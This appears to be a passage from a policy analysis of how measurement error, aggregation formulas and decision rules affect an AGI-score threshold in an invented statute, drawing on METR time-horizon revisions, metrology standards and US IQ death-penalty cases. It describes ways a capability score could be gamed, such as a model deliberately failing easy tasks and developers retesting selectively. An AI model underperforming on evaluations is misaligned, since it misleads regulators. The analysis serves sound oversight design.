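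The authority should therefore use different graders in different administrations and calculate the standard deviation from the complete totals. Testers should also vary the scaffold if the statute allows any competent one, because the choice of scaffold is then another source of error. If the statute names one scaffold, its effect is part of what the score is meant to measure.

### Why a line at 100 is different

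A legislature that wanted a duty to begin at AGI might set the threshold at 100. A model can reach 80 through many combinations of components, and a lucky pass on one can make up for an unlucky failure on another. But to reach 100, it has to pass every component in the same administration.

The published results list 47 components. With a round fifty, each independent and each with a 99% chance of passing, the chance of passing them all is

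0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

A model this capable would score below 100 in about two administrations out of five. To reach 100 in 95% of administrations, it would need a 99.9% chance of passing each component.

Its true score would also be 99, not 100, because no model can score above 100 to offset its lower scores. Read literally, a statute with its line at a true score of 100 would therefore never apply to a model with any chance of failing a component. If the statute instead required only one measured score of 100, it would eventually apply to most of these near-perfect models, provided testers kept repeating the test. With ten independent attempts, the model above would almost certainly score 100 at least once.

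Shared causes can also have opposite effects at the two lines. In the example at 80, they reduce the chance of reaching the line from 83% to as little as 60%. At 100, they increase the chance, because failures that happen together affect fewer administrations of the test. If all fifty components always passed or failed together, the model would score 100 in 99% of administrations.

A score of 100 is therefore a poor legal threshold for a measured total. A threshold of about 95 would allow for a few failures, but a model could also reach it while missing half the points for long-term memory storage.

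### The effect of changing the formula

Everything so far assumes that adding the points is the right way to combine them. Applying a different formula to the same component results can change the score far more than measurement error does.

Fares Fourati proposes a stricter formula in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, on the grounds that great strength in one ability should not make up for a complete lack of another. It uses a family of averages that penalise weak abilities to different degrees. For ability scores s₁ to s₁₀, each out of 100, the average with exponent *k* is

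((s₁ᵏ + … + s₁₀ᵏ) / 10)^(1/k)

When *k* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. Lower values of *k* give the weakest abilities more influence. When *k* is 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The coherence measure averages the results over all values of *k* from −1 to 1.

| Formula | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean (k = 1) | 27% | 58% |
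| k = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (k = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| k = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (k = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's zero for memory storage causes most of the drop. A system with the same zero but full marks for everything else would score 90, well above the threshold of 80, but only about 38 on the coherence measure.

The coherence measure also depends heavily on an arbitrary number. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Replacing GPT-5's zero with 1% of full marks instead would raise its geometric mean from 16 to about 39 and its coherence score from 24 to about 36.

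Fourati offers some outside support for the lower figure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles. This is weak evidence because a percentage on one benchmark isn't on the same scale as a percentage of human ability. The stronger argument is that people with a severe deficit in one ability often struggle with tasks that also use other abilities. That supports some penalty for uneven scores but doesn't show how large it should be.

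The data in this paper also suggest why GPT-5's score fell by one point between the October and December versions. Its ten ability scores average 58 only if working memory is worth 5 points, but the working memory components, which Fourati copied from the same source, add up to 4. The October total therefore probably contained an addition error that the December version corrected.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time, by fitting a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, the calculation included an unintended penalty on steep curves. This made the curves too shallow, which raised the estimates for the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, although their answers hadn't changed.

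METR then tried other reasonable analysis choices. Different curves lowered recent time horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks reduced the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

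In another test, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, which raised the estimate for long tasks. If a statute used such a formula, a developer could raise its model's score by making it fail a few easy questions. The AGI Score doesn't have this problem because it is a sum, and passing another component never lowers it.

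Most of the alternative estimates stayed within METR's 95% bands only because the bands were so wide, often extending from half the estimate to double it. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of formula. Adding tasks can reduce that uncertainty. When METR added 58 in January 2026, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

METR can also check its formulas against data by fitting a curve without one family of tasks and seeing how well it predicts the results on that family. A version that gave every model the same slope predicted best. This kind of check can't determine the right weights for the AGI Score, because they depend on a view about what general intelligence consists of. Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights "one of many possible configurations" and accept that others could be reasonable.

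### Testing how much the choices matter

Statisticians have faced this problem for decades with indices that rank countries by innovation or competitiveness. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It covers ways of setting weights, compares additive formulas with ones that limit how far a high score on one component can offset a low score on another, and treats uncertainty and sensitivity analysis as a separate step in building an index.

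*Sensitivity analysis*, a chapter in an online guide to composite indicators, distinguishes between the two analyses. Uncertainty analysis estimates how much the final scores could vary given the doubts about how to build the index, and sensitivity analysis identifies which of those doubts affect the scores most.

For the AGI Score, an analyst would list the choices on which reasonable people could differ, such as the weights, the formula and the cut scores, and set a plausible range for each. A computer would then pick a combination at random, recalculate the total from the same test results, and repeat this several thousand times. The spread of the totals is the result of the uncertainty analysis. For example, if each ability's weight varied randomly between 5 and 15 points before the weights were rescaled to total 100, most of GPT-5's scores would fall between about 51 and 63, compared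 with 57 under equal weights.

To measure the influence of one choice, the analyst holds it at a particular value and averages the totals over all the other choices. If that average changes a lot when the chosen value changes, the choice matters. The usual measure, known as a first-order Sobol' index, is

variance of these averages / variance of all the totals

An index of 0.7 for the formula would mean that the choice of formula alone explains 70% of the variance. A second measure, the total effect, also counts how one choice changes the influence of another. The OECD calculates both measures for an index of countries' technological achievement.

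In the worked example in another guide's chapter, also called *Sensitivity analysis*, the choice of formula had the largest effect and the weights had the smallest. These effects depend on the data. If a model had the same score in all ten abilities, neither the weights nor the choice of average would change the composite score.

A component's stated weight can also differ from its actual influence on an index. *Ratings and Rankings* found that correlations between components usually prevent an index's designers from giving each component its intended importance by adjusting the weights alone. In the AGI Score, mathematics counts for 10 points, but it contributes nothing to the difference between two models that both have full marks in it.

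Suppose a model's measured score is 82, with full marks in four abilities, 9 points in working memory, 8 each in retrieval, vision and hearing, 7 in speed and only 2 in memory storage. The table shows how other formulas would change its score. When one ability's weight changes, the other abilities split the remaining weight equally.

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| The statute's formula: ten equal weights, added | 82 |
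| Memory storage worth 5% | 85 |
| Speed left out | 83 |
| Geometric mean | 76 |
| Memory storage worth 20% | 75 |
| Coherence measure | 75 |
| Harmonic mean | 65 |

The authority could report this as a score of 82, with a 95% band of 76 to 88 under the statute's formula and a range of 65 to 85 across alternative formulas. It should keep the two ranges separate because more testing would narrow the band but leave the range across formulas about as wide. The range across formulas also has no confidence level, since nobody can say how likely a particular set of weights is to be correct.

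Only the statute's formula would determine which side of the threshold the model is on. The alternatives are most useful to legislators before they choose a formula, and later to anyone deciding whether to revise it. In this example, they show that the result depends mainly on the weight given to memory storage, and choosing that weight is a policy decision that further testing cannot settle.

The authority should pre-register its list of alternatives along with the rest of the specification. It should also publish the results for every component, including the raw percentages. Anyone could then recalculate the total with different weights or cut scores.

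## Choosing a rule for a score whose band crosses the line

Under the invented statute, a developer either has the duties or does not. A measured score of 79 with a band from 73 to 85 doesn't clearly support either outcome. The authority therefore needs a *decision rule*, a written rule that turns a score and its uncertainty into "over the line" or "not over".

Factories and laboratories face the same problem. A manufacturer may have to show that a ball bearing wobbles by less than 2 micrometres, using a gauge that has its own error. The main guide is OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), also known as JCGM 106. OIML, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, harmonises countries' rules on measuring instruments. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, applies the guide to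 everyday testing. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023) reproduces ISO 14253-1, the international standard for machined parts. Under all three, people should settle the rule before they measure anything.

### Three basic rules

Suppose that one administration gives a model 79, with a standard error of 3 and so a 95% band of about 73 to 85.

The *measured-score rule* ignores the band and applies the duties at a measured 80 or more, so they don't apply to this model. It favours neither kind of mistake. OIML calls it simple acceptance or "shared risk", because both sides agree to accept the risk of a mistake. People who use it usually also limit how uncertain the measurement may be. In one of OIML's examples, twice the standard error can be at most a third of the largest error allowed for the instrument. A statute could similarly exclude any score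 with a standard error above 1.5.

The *upper-end rule* applies the duties if the upper end of the band reaches 80, which happens at a measured score of 74.1 or more, so the model with 79 gets the duties. This rule reduces missed triggers but increases false ones. The margin between 74.1 and 80 is a *guard band*. Factories use the same method when they accept a part only if it measures inside the limit by a margin. OIML gives the example of 100 electrical resistors, of which 90 meet the specification. With a narrow guard band, the inspection rejects nine of the ten bad resistors but also seven good ones, so almost half of the rejected resistors are good.

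The *lower-end rule* applies the duties only if the lower end of the band is above 80, which takes a measured score of about 85.9. This makes false triggers rarer but missed triggers more common. Police use a rule like this for speeding. In OIML's example, the limit is 100 km/h, the radar has a standard error of 2%, and the police want to be 99.9% sure before they issue a ticket. They therefore issue tickets only from 107 km/h. The same level of certainty under the statute would require a measured score of 89.3.

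The table shows how often each rule would apply the duties after a single administration.

| True score | Measured-score rule | Upper-end rule | Lower-end rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 2% | 48% | Under 0.1% |
| 78 | 25% | 90% | 0.4% |
| 80 | 50% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 82 | 75% | 99.6% | 10% |
| 86 | 98% | Over 99.9% | 52% |

The lower-end rule almost never burdens a developer wrongly, but it misses nearly half of the models that are six points over the line. The upper-end rule catches almost every model that is over the line, but it also catches about half of those that are six points under.

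Drafters who ask for "95% confidence" also need to say whether they mean a two-sided band or one-sided confidence that the model is over the line. A two-sided 95% band leaves 2.5% on each side, so a score whose band just clears the line gives 97.5% confidence that the model is over it. If the law requires only 95% confidence that the model is over the line, the margin is 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the duties start at a score of 84.9 instead of 85.9. The 2017 edition of ISO 14253-1 made a similar change, replacing a default margin of about two standard errors with a default probability of 95%.

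ILAC also describes a report with four results: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. With a guard band of two standard errors, the statute's version would have boundaries at 74, 80 and 86, and a 79 would fall in the conditional category just below the line. That describes the evidence accurately, but someone still has to decide whether the developer must hire an auditor. ISO 14253-1 settles results that are too close to call against whoever has the burden of proof, whether that is a supplier who must show that a part meets the specification or a customer who must show that it doesn't.

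Testers have started to apply such rules to AI products. Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, propose an index for checking whether a system performs well enough to use:

(average result − required minimum) / (average result − lower end of the band)

An index below 1 means the band crosses the required minimum, and the system fails. If a fraud detector catches 89% of frauds on average, with a band from 87% to 91%, and the contract requires 88%, the index is 0.5. This lower-end rule protects the customer here because the developer wants a high score. Under a statute that imposes duties on developers of high-scoring systems, the same formula would protect the developer, so a legislature that copied it from a product standard could end up with a less cautious rule than it intended.

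### A model exactly on the line

Measured scores fall above and below the true score about equally often. So under the measured-score rule, a model with a true score of exactly 80 triggers the duties in about half of its tests, no matter how precise the tests are.

*Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves a version of this for factories. Manufacturers often approve a production process if an index of its quality, calculated from perhaps 20 to 50 sample parts, is at least 1.33. If the true index equals the required value, the chance of approval approaches 50% as the sample grows, so collecting more data does not settle the decision. The proof assumes that the errors approach a bell curve in large samples, and it excludes processes centered exactly between their limits.

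The AGI Score also comes in whole points, and a score of exactly 80 meets the threshold. With a standard error of 3, a model whose true score is 80 would therefore trigger the duties in about 57% of single administrations. Averaging several administrations allows fractional scores and brings the figure back towards 50%.

Precision helps models that are near the line but not on it. With a standard error of 3, any model with a true score between 78 and 82 has at least a one-in-four chance of each verdict. Four independent administrations halve the standard error and narrow that range to 79–81. Jiang and Yang show that the range always narrows with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing it to 79.9–80.1 would take about 400 administrations.

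Whichever rule is chosen, some models will have an even chance of being classified as above or below the line. With a standard error of 3, these are models with a true score of 74.1 under the upper-end rule and 85.9 under the lower-end rule.

### Weighing a false trigger against a missed one

The three basic rules don't ask how bad each mistake would be. A cost-based rule does. Let P be the probability, given the test results, that the model's true score is 80 or more. If the authority applies the duties, it is wrong with probability 1 − P, and the expected cost is

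(1 − P) × C(false trigger)

If it doesn't apply them, it is wrong with probability P, and the expected cost is

P × C(missed trigger)

Applying the duties is cheaper when the second amount is larger than the first, which rearranges to

P > C(false trigger) / (C(false trigger) + C(missed trigger))

*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) uses the same formula, which comes from standard decision theory, for approving production processes.

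To calculate P, the authority needs a prior. The usual choice is a *flat prior*, which treats every true score as equally likely before the test. With a flat prior and a bell-shaped error, a measured 79 gives

P = Φ((79 − 80) / 3) ≈ 0.37

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose a missed trigger is four times as bad as a false one. The cut-off probability is then 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. The model has a 0.37 probability of being above the line, which exceeds the cut-off, so the authority applies the duties even though the model is probably below the line. If a false trigger counts as a loss of one unit, applying the duties has an expected loss of 0.63 and holding back has an expected loss of 1.48. The probability falls to 0.2 when the score is 0.84 standard errors below the line, so the authority applies the duties at scores of 80 − 0.84 × 3 ≈ 77.5 or higher.

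If the law instead requires 95% confidence that the true score is above 80, the authority acts only on scores of at least 80 + 1.645 × 3 = 84.9, and a model that scores 79 is 5.9 points short. The table gives the starting point for other cost ratios.

| Cost of a missed trigger compared with a false one | Probability needed | Duties start at |
|---|---|---|
| 19 times as much | 5% | 75.1 |
| 9 times | 10% | 76.2 |
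| 4 times | 20% | 77.5 |
| The same | 50% | 80.0 |
| A quarter as much | 80% | 82.5 |
| One nineteenth as much | 95% | 84.9 |

Requiring 95% certainty therefore means treating a false trigger as 19 times worse than a missed one. That could be reasonable if the duty were a permanent ban on the model, but it is hard to justify for an outside audit, because an unnecessary audit takes a few weeks and some of the developer's money.

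The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the value of further testing. At a score of 79, the expected cost of the authority's best decision is 0.63 times the cost of a false trigger. If an unnecessary audit costs $2 million, even a perfect test would save only about $1.3 million on average, and a real test would save less. OIML notes that better measurement is worth buying only if it prevents mistakes that would cost more than the measurement.

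### How more administrations change the answer

Four independent administrations reduce the standard error from 3 to 3/√4 = 1.5, which brings both starting points closer to 80. Errors that all four administrations share, such as the severity of a single panel of graders, don't average out. A standard error of 3 means a variance of 9. If 4 of those 9 units are shared, the standard error of the average is

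√(4 + 5/4) ≈ 2.3

| Evidence | Standard error | Duties start at, if a missed trigger costs four times as much | Duties start at, if the law requires 95% proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One administration | 3.0 | 77.5 | 84.9 |
| Four, fully independent | 1.5 | 78.7 | 82.5 |
| Four, with 4 units of variance shared | 2.3 | 78.1 | 83.8 |
| Any number, with 4 units shared | At least 2.0 | At most 78.3 | At least 83.3 |

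An authority that overlooked the shared error would claim a 95% probability at an average of 82.5 when the real probability was about 86%, and a developer's lawyer could fairly challenge that claim.

These figures also assume that the authority knows the standard error. If it has to estimate the standard error from the same four totals, the estimate could easily be too small, so the margin should be wider. In an OIML example, a laboratory screens farm animals for nandrolone, a steroid with a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. Because the laboratory estimated its error from only ten samples, it multiplies that error by 1.83 instead of 1.645 and treats an animal as suspect from 2.37 micrograms per litre. With four administrations, the multiplier is 2.35. If the administrations were independent and their average had an estimated standard error of 1.5, 95% proof would start at 83.5 instead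 of 82.5.

### Rules for retests

A close result makes both sides want another test, and if one side controls the retests, the results can be biased even under a sound decision rule. ILAC notes that the same measurement can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one, so it wants the rule agreed before anyone measures. For the same reason, the number of times the test will be given should also be agreed in advance.

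Suppose a model has a true score of 77, each administration of the test has an independent standard error of 3, and the duties apply at 80. The table compares an authority that uses the highest score with one that averages all the scores.

| Administrations | Highest score, on average | Chance that the highest reaches 80 | Chance that the average reaches 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.0 | 16% | 16% |
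| 2 | 78.7 | 29% | 8% |
| 4 | 80.1 | 50% | 2% |
| 10 | 81.6 | 82% | 0.1% |

Using the highest score increases the error with every extra test, while averaging reduces it. Using the lowest score creates an equal bias in the other direction, so a developer whose model has a true score of 83 could test it four times in private and submit the lowest result, which would be under 80 half the time.

Stopping at a favourable score biases the result when the developer repeats whole administrations, just as it does with single runs, even if the developer reports every score honestly. If the developer can order up to four administrations and stop as soon as the running average is below 80, a model with a true score of exactly 80 avoids the duties 73% of the time. If only the developer can request a second administration, and does so after an unfavourable first one, that model's chance of triggering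 the duties falls from 50% to 37.5% if the authority averages the two scores, and to 25% if the new score replaces the old one.

The formula for P doesn't detect any of this, because it uses only the scores and ignores the reason for stopping. The authority has to prevent the problem with rules about the testing itself:

- Fix the number of administrations in advance. Four would be a reasonable start.
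- Count every completed administration, and average them all.
- Cancel an administration only for a fault on a list written beforehand, such as a server failure, and decide this before anyone sees the score.
- Let neither side stop the series or extend it because of the results.
- If the developer asks for a new series on an unchanged model, add the new scores to the old ones.

The last rule matters because a developer could otherwise keep requesting new series until one averaged below the line. Suppose a model has a true score of 82, the authority uses a line of 80, and the average of a series of four has a standard error of 1.5. A single series has about a 9% chance of averaging below 80. If the developer can request a new series every two months and keep the lowest result, it has a 44% chance of escaping the duties at some point in a year.

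The authority can still save money on clear cases. It could test the model once, decide immediately if the score is below 70 or above 90, and otherwise test it three more times and average all four scores. Both sides would know in advance which scores lead to more testing, and a model whose true score is at the threshold would almost never get an immediate verdict.

### Whether anyone can estimate the costs

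A developer might object that nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a missed trigger. An unexamined model might do no harm, or it might help someone attack a power grid, so an estimate of the average harm would be little more than a guess.

But the cost-based rule requires only the ratio of the two costs, and a rough ratio is often enough. With a measured score of 79 and a standard error of 3, applying the duties has the lower expected cost whenever a missed trigger costs more than 1.7 times as much as a false one. Someone who puts the ratio at 3 and someone who puts it at 30 would therefore both apply the duties.

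A legislature that declines to choose a ratio will still get one, but without having debated it. The measured-score rule treats the two mistakes as equally bad, and a 95% proof requirement uses a ratio of 19 to 1 in the developer's favour. Jiang and Yang describe fixed thresholds and guard bands as implicit approximations to rules that weigh how bad each mistake is.

The objection is stronger against another part of the formula, which treats every missed trigger as equally serious. Missing a model with a true score of 80.1 is surely less serious than missing one at 88. If the weight of each mistake instead grows in proportion to the true score's distance from the line, and missed triggers still count four times as much per point, the duties start at 78.4 rather than 77.5. The model with 79 gets the duties under either version, but one with 78 gets them only under the original formula. The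 statute should therefore state the starting score or the exact formula, as well as the ratio.

### Whether a guard band only moves the line

A critic could say that if the authority acts only on scores of 84.9 or higher, the real threshold is 84.9 and the 80 in the statute has no practical effect. A model whose true score is 84.9 now has about an even chance of being measured above or below the line, as a model at 80 did before.

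According to ILAC, the World Anti-Doping Agency bases its guard band on a fixed level of error. The agency takes the largest standard error it allows any laboratory to have for a substance, multiplies it by 1.645 and adds the result to the legal threshold. Every laboratory uses the same margin, however precise its equipment is, so an athlete's result doesn't depend on which laboratory's margin is wider. An AI authority could do the same. With a maximum standard error of 3, all developers would face the same starting score of 84.9.

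But the line in the statute still determines which outcomes count as mistakes, and therefore how wide the margin should be. When testing improves, the authority can recalculate the margin without asking the legislature for a new line. If the standard error falls to 1.5, the score required for 95% proof falls to 82.5. A model with a true score of 83 would then trigger the duties 64% of the time, compared with 10% if the required score had stayed at 84.9.

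The critic is right when the limit already allows for measurement error. ILAC notes that some standards set limits this way, and that the measured value should then be compared with the limit directly. If legislators set the line at 80 because they were worried about models at 85 and wanted a safety margin, an authority that acts from 77.5 adds a second margin. The statute should state whether its number already includes one.

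### Whether the flat prior is arbitrary

The probability of 0.37 depends on treating every true score as equally likely before the test. That assumption is unrealistic, because the predecessor's score and other benchmarks give some indication of a model's true score, and most models may be well below the line.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' text of ISO 14253-1 makes the assumption openly, stating that the standard isn't meant to consider prior knowledge of the objects being measured. OIML defends the assumption for cases where people know little beforehand compared with what they learn from the measurement. Jiang and Yang reach the same formula without choosing a prior, by using a confidence distribution. In this example, their reasoning amounts to calculating how often a model with a true score of exactly 80 would measure 79 or less, which is also 37%. The number therefore isn't just a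 product of the flat prior, but this only partly answers the objection to using one, because the cost-based rule needs the probability that this particular model is over the line.

Earlier evidence about the true score can change the authority's decision. Suppose it suggests a score of about 74, with a standard deviation of 4. Combining that with the measured 79 gives an estimate of 77.2, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The probability that the true score is at or above 80 then falls from 37% to 12%, which is below the 20% cut-off, so the authority would no longer act. If the earlier evidence had suggested 84, with the same standard deviation, the probability would be 63%.

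More testing reduces this influence slowly. If four independent administrations average 79, the flat prior gives 25%. The two alternative priors give about 12% and 39%, which are still on different sides of the cut-off. After 16 administrations with the same average, all three probabilities are below 20%.

Using the earlier evidence would probably make the decisions more accurate. But two models with identical results could then have different legal duties because one company's previous model was weaker, and each side would hire experts to argue for a prior that favored it. A flat prior is therefore a reasonable convention if legislators want each model judged on its own test, provided they write it into the statute before anyone knows the score.

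## How courts have treated measurement error at a legal limit

Courts usually have to deal with measurement error after the score exists and someone's fate depends on it, whereas factories and laboratories can agree on a decision rule before they measure anything. The closest precedent for an AI score whose margin of error spans a legal threshold is American death-penalty law, where a state's power to execute a prisoner can depend on an IQ cutoff of 70.

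In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that executing people with intellectual disability violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The Court left states to define the condition. The usual medical definition has three parts: significantly low intellectual functioning, serious difficulty with the demands of everyday life (deficits in adaptive functioning), and onset in childhood. Psychologists assess the first part mainly with IQ tests, which have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 15, so a score of 70 is about two standard deviations below the mean.

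### Why Florida could not stop at 71

Florida's courts would not hear other evidence of intellectual disability unless a prisoner had an IQ score of 70 or below. Freddie Lee Hall, who was on death row for murder, had taken nine IQ tests in 40 years and scored between 60 and 80. The sentencing court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons. The remaining seven were between 71 and 80, so Hall's disability claim failed.

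In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Florida's strict IQ cutoff of 70 for claims of intellectual disability in death penalty cases was unconstitutional. Florida had treated the score as final when experts would have considered other evidence, and it had ignored the test's standard error. The majority noted that a score of 71 represents a range of 66 to 76 with 95% confidence, or 68.5 to 73.5 with 68% confidence, which implies a standard error of about 2.5. With a flat prior, a person who scores 71 has roughly a one-in-three chance of having a true IQ of 70 or below.

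The majority gave several reasons why scores vary, including the person's health, practice from earlier tests, the location, the examiner's manner, judgment in scoring some answers, and lucky guesses. These resemble the sources of error in AI testing. The majority also warned that a flawed test, or one that examiners give in the same flawed way every time, can repeatedly produce similar wrong scores, so even a consistent set of scores is not conclusive.

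States could still set the cutoff at 70 if their courts allowed for the standard error. Hall's lawyers did not challenge the states that used a cutoff of 75, which in effect adds a guard band of two standard errors. In a closing passage quoted in the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, the majority wrote that Hall "may or may not be intellectually disabled", but that he had to have the chance to present his evidence. He was entitled to a fuller hearing because 70 fell within the margin of error, but he could still lose at that hearing.

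### Why Texas could not trim the range

Bobby James Moore, a prisoner in Texas, had seven IQ scores. A state court accepted six of them, which averaged 70.66, and found him intellectually disabled. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, rejected five of the seven as unreliable and kept only a 78 and a 74. Those two scores average 76, so the choice of tests raised his average by more than five points.

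Moore's IQ score of 74 had an error range of 69 to 79, but the Texas judges discounted the lower end. They reasoned that he had taken the test on death row while withdrawn and depressed, and that a prisoner facing execution has a reason to do badly. They concluded that his true IQ was probably in the upper part of the range.

In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), five of the eight participating U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected this reasoning. They held that other sources of imprecision in testing a particular person cannot narrow the range that comes from the test itself. Because that range extended below 70, the Texas judges also had to consider how Moore coped with everyday life.

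The majority was right that extra sources of error can't make a measurement more precise. But depression probably lowers scores, so it could still have been a reason to raise the estimate of Moore's IQ. The ruling rules out that correction, perhaps wisely, because a court that wants a particular result can nearly always find something unusual about the day of the test. When the case returned, the Texas court ruled against Moore again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), the Supreme Court then concluded in 2019 that he was intellectually disabled.

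### Five scores and no ruling

Neither decision told courts how to combine several scores. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) was meant to settle that question. An Alabama jury convicted Joseph Clifton Smith of murder in 1998. Over about 35 years, he scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests. Alabama required him to prove that his IQ was more likely than not 70 or below, along with the other two parts of the definition of intellectual disability.

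His lowest score, 72, had a range of 69 to 75. That range extends only one standard error, or 3 points, on either side, which gives about 68% confidence. The 95% range would be roughly 66 to 78. On two later tests, he scored 74, with a 95% range of 70 to 79, and 78, with a 95% range of 72 to 83. Justice Samuel Alito pointed out that the Court had never told judges which confidence level to use, although the choice can determine whether a range reaches 70.

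A federal trial judge called the case close, considered evidence about Smith's everyday life, and found him intellectually disabled. The appeals court agreed in 2023, relying on the lower end of the error range for his lowest score. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent the case back to ask whether that was the only basis for the decision. The appeals court replied that it had weighed all the evidence together, and it rejected any rule that a single low score is enough.

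The justices then agreed to decide how courts should weigh multiple scores and heard arguments in December 2025. On 21 May 2026 they dismissed the case without a ruling, which left the decision in Smith's favor in place and the general question unanswered. Four justices dissented, two wrote in support of the dismissal, and the other three gave no reasons.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Alito's dissent describes three acceptable methods, and three other justices joined that part. The first is to calculate a composite score, which combines the tests into a single, more precise estimate. If the statistics for a composite aren't available, a court can use the median score, which was 74 for Smith, provided that the 95% ranges of all the scores overlap. The third method is to have an expert judge where the scores cluster.

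The composite is the most rigorous of the three, but it isn't simply an average. Fewer people average 74.6 on five different tests, as Smith did, than score 74.6 on any one of them, because most people who do badly on one test do somewhat better on another. The composite accounts for this by moving the combined score further from 100. The usual formula is

composite = 100 + D / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

where D is the sum of the scores' distances from 100, *k* is the number of tests, and *r* is the average correlation between them. Smith's five distances add up to −127. None of the experts in his case calculated a composite, and the correlations between his particular tests are unknown. The table shows the result for three possible values, assuming that each test has an independent standard error of 3.

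| Average correlation | Composite score | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73.5 | 70.8 to 76.3 |
| 0.8 | 72.3 | 69.4 to 75.2 |
| 0.7 | 70.9 | 67.8 to 73.9 |

Alito would let a court reject a claim on the scores alone if the composite score's error band stays above 70. Smith's five scores were all above 70, but whether his composite's error band stays above 70 depends on how closely the tests correlate. Alito's most rigorous method could therefore have left Smith's claim open.

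Both sides cited the same chapter of the American Psychological Association's handbook on intellectual disability. Alito cited it for the composite and the median, while Justice Sonia Sotomayor cited its advice to look at the 95% range for each score and use clinical judgment to interpret all the scores together. Kevin McGrew co-wrote both that chapter and the paper that introduced the AGI Score. The chapter and the AGI Score apply ideas from the same field, and Alito's definition of a person's true IQ matches the definition of a model's true score, but these connections give the AGI Score no legal standing.

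### The objection to the lowest score

In a part of the dissent that only Justice Clarence Thomas joined, Alito called it "indefensible" to rely on the lower end of the lowest score's error range. Values near the middle of a range are more likely than values at its ends. He imagined a student who takes an IQ test every year and gets five scores of 100, five in the 90s, one in the 80s and one 71. Under a lowest-score rule, the 71 alone would prevent a court from using the scores to reject the claim.

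Alito is right about the statistics. Under a flat prior, a single score of 72 with a standard error of 3 gives about a 25% chance that the true IQ is 70 or below, well short of "more likely than not". The rule also becomes easier to satisfy with every extra test. A score of 73 or lower satisfies it, because a range of one standard error then reaches 70. Someone with a true IQ of 76 has a 16% chance of scoring that low on one test, and a 58% chance of doing so at least once in five independent tests.

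Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied to Alito without defending the lowest-score rule. She wrote that he was attacking an opinion the Court had already thrown out, that the appeals court's later opinion rested on all the evidence, and that there was no agreed method for the Court to impose. Alabama had suggested several methods, including the median, the average, a composite, the overlap between the ranges and the highest score. It had not asked the trial judge to use any of them, and apparently no state legislature or court had required any of them.

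For close scores, Sotomayor would have courts look at how the person functions, as clinicians do. The judge in Smith's case had heard about his schooling, his family's recollections and his ability to manage daily tasks. Alito objected that the lower courts had used this evidence to lower their estimate of Smith's IQ, repeating the Texas court's mistake in the opposite direction. In his view, trouble buying groceries does not show that a test score is too high. Sotomayor answered that the judge had accepted the full range for every score and used the other evidence to decide whether Smith was disabled.

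The justices disagreed less about statistics than about what Smith had to prove. If he had to prove that his true IQ was 70 or below, his scores make that unlikely. Even the composite of 72.3 would give only about a 6% chance. If he had to prove that he had an intellectual disability, the scores are one piece of evidence among several, and a judge could reasonably find that the rest outweighed them. Sotomayor quoted the *Hall* majority, which had called intellectual disability "a condition, not a number".

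A serious drawback of Sotomayor's approach is that outcomes are hard to predict. Alito warned that without clear rules these cases would become battles between experts, and the lower courts in Smith's case had admitted that the result largely depended on which expert the judge believed. Sotomayor correctly replied that Alito's third method also depends on an expert's judgment, but that doesn't make outcomes under her approach more predictable.

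### Whether errors mostly lower a score

Alito also argued that Smith's higher scores deserved more weight. He cited psychologists who say that anxiety, lack of sleep, poor cooperation and deliberate failure reduce a score, and that there is "no reason why" a test would overestimate someone's intelligence. If so, the lowest score would usually be the least accurate.

Alito's argument that most errors lower an IQ score goes too far. The majority in *Hall* had noted that practice and lucky guessing can raise a score. The argument also fits badly with his other objection, which assumes that scores form a bell curve around the true IQ and so are too high as often as they are too low. If true IQ means the average over many independent tests, a high score is no more informative than an equally distant low one. An argument that most errors lower the score has to be about something other than that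 average, such as the best a person can do when rested and trying hard.

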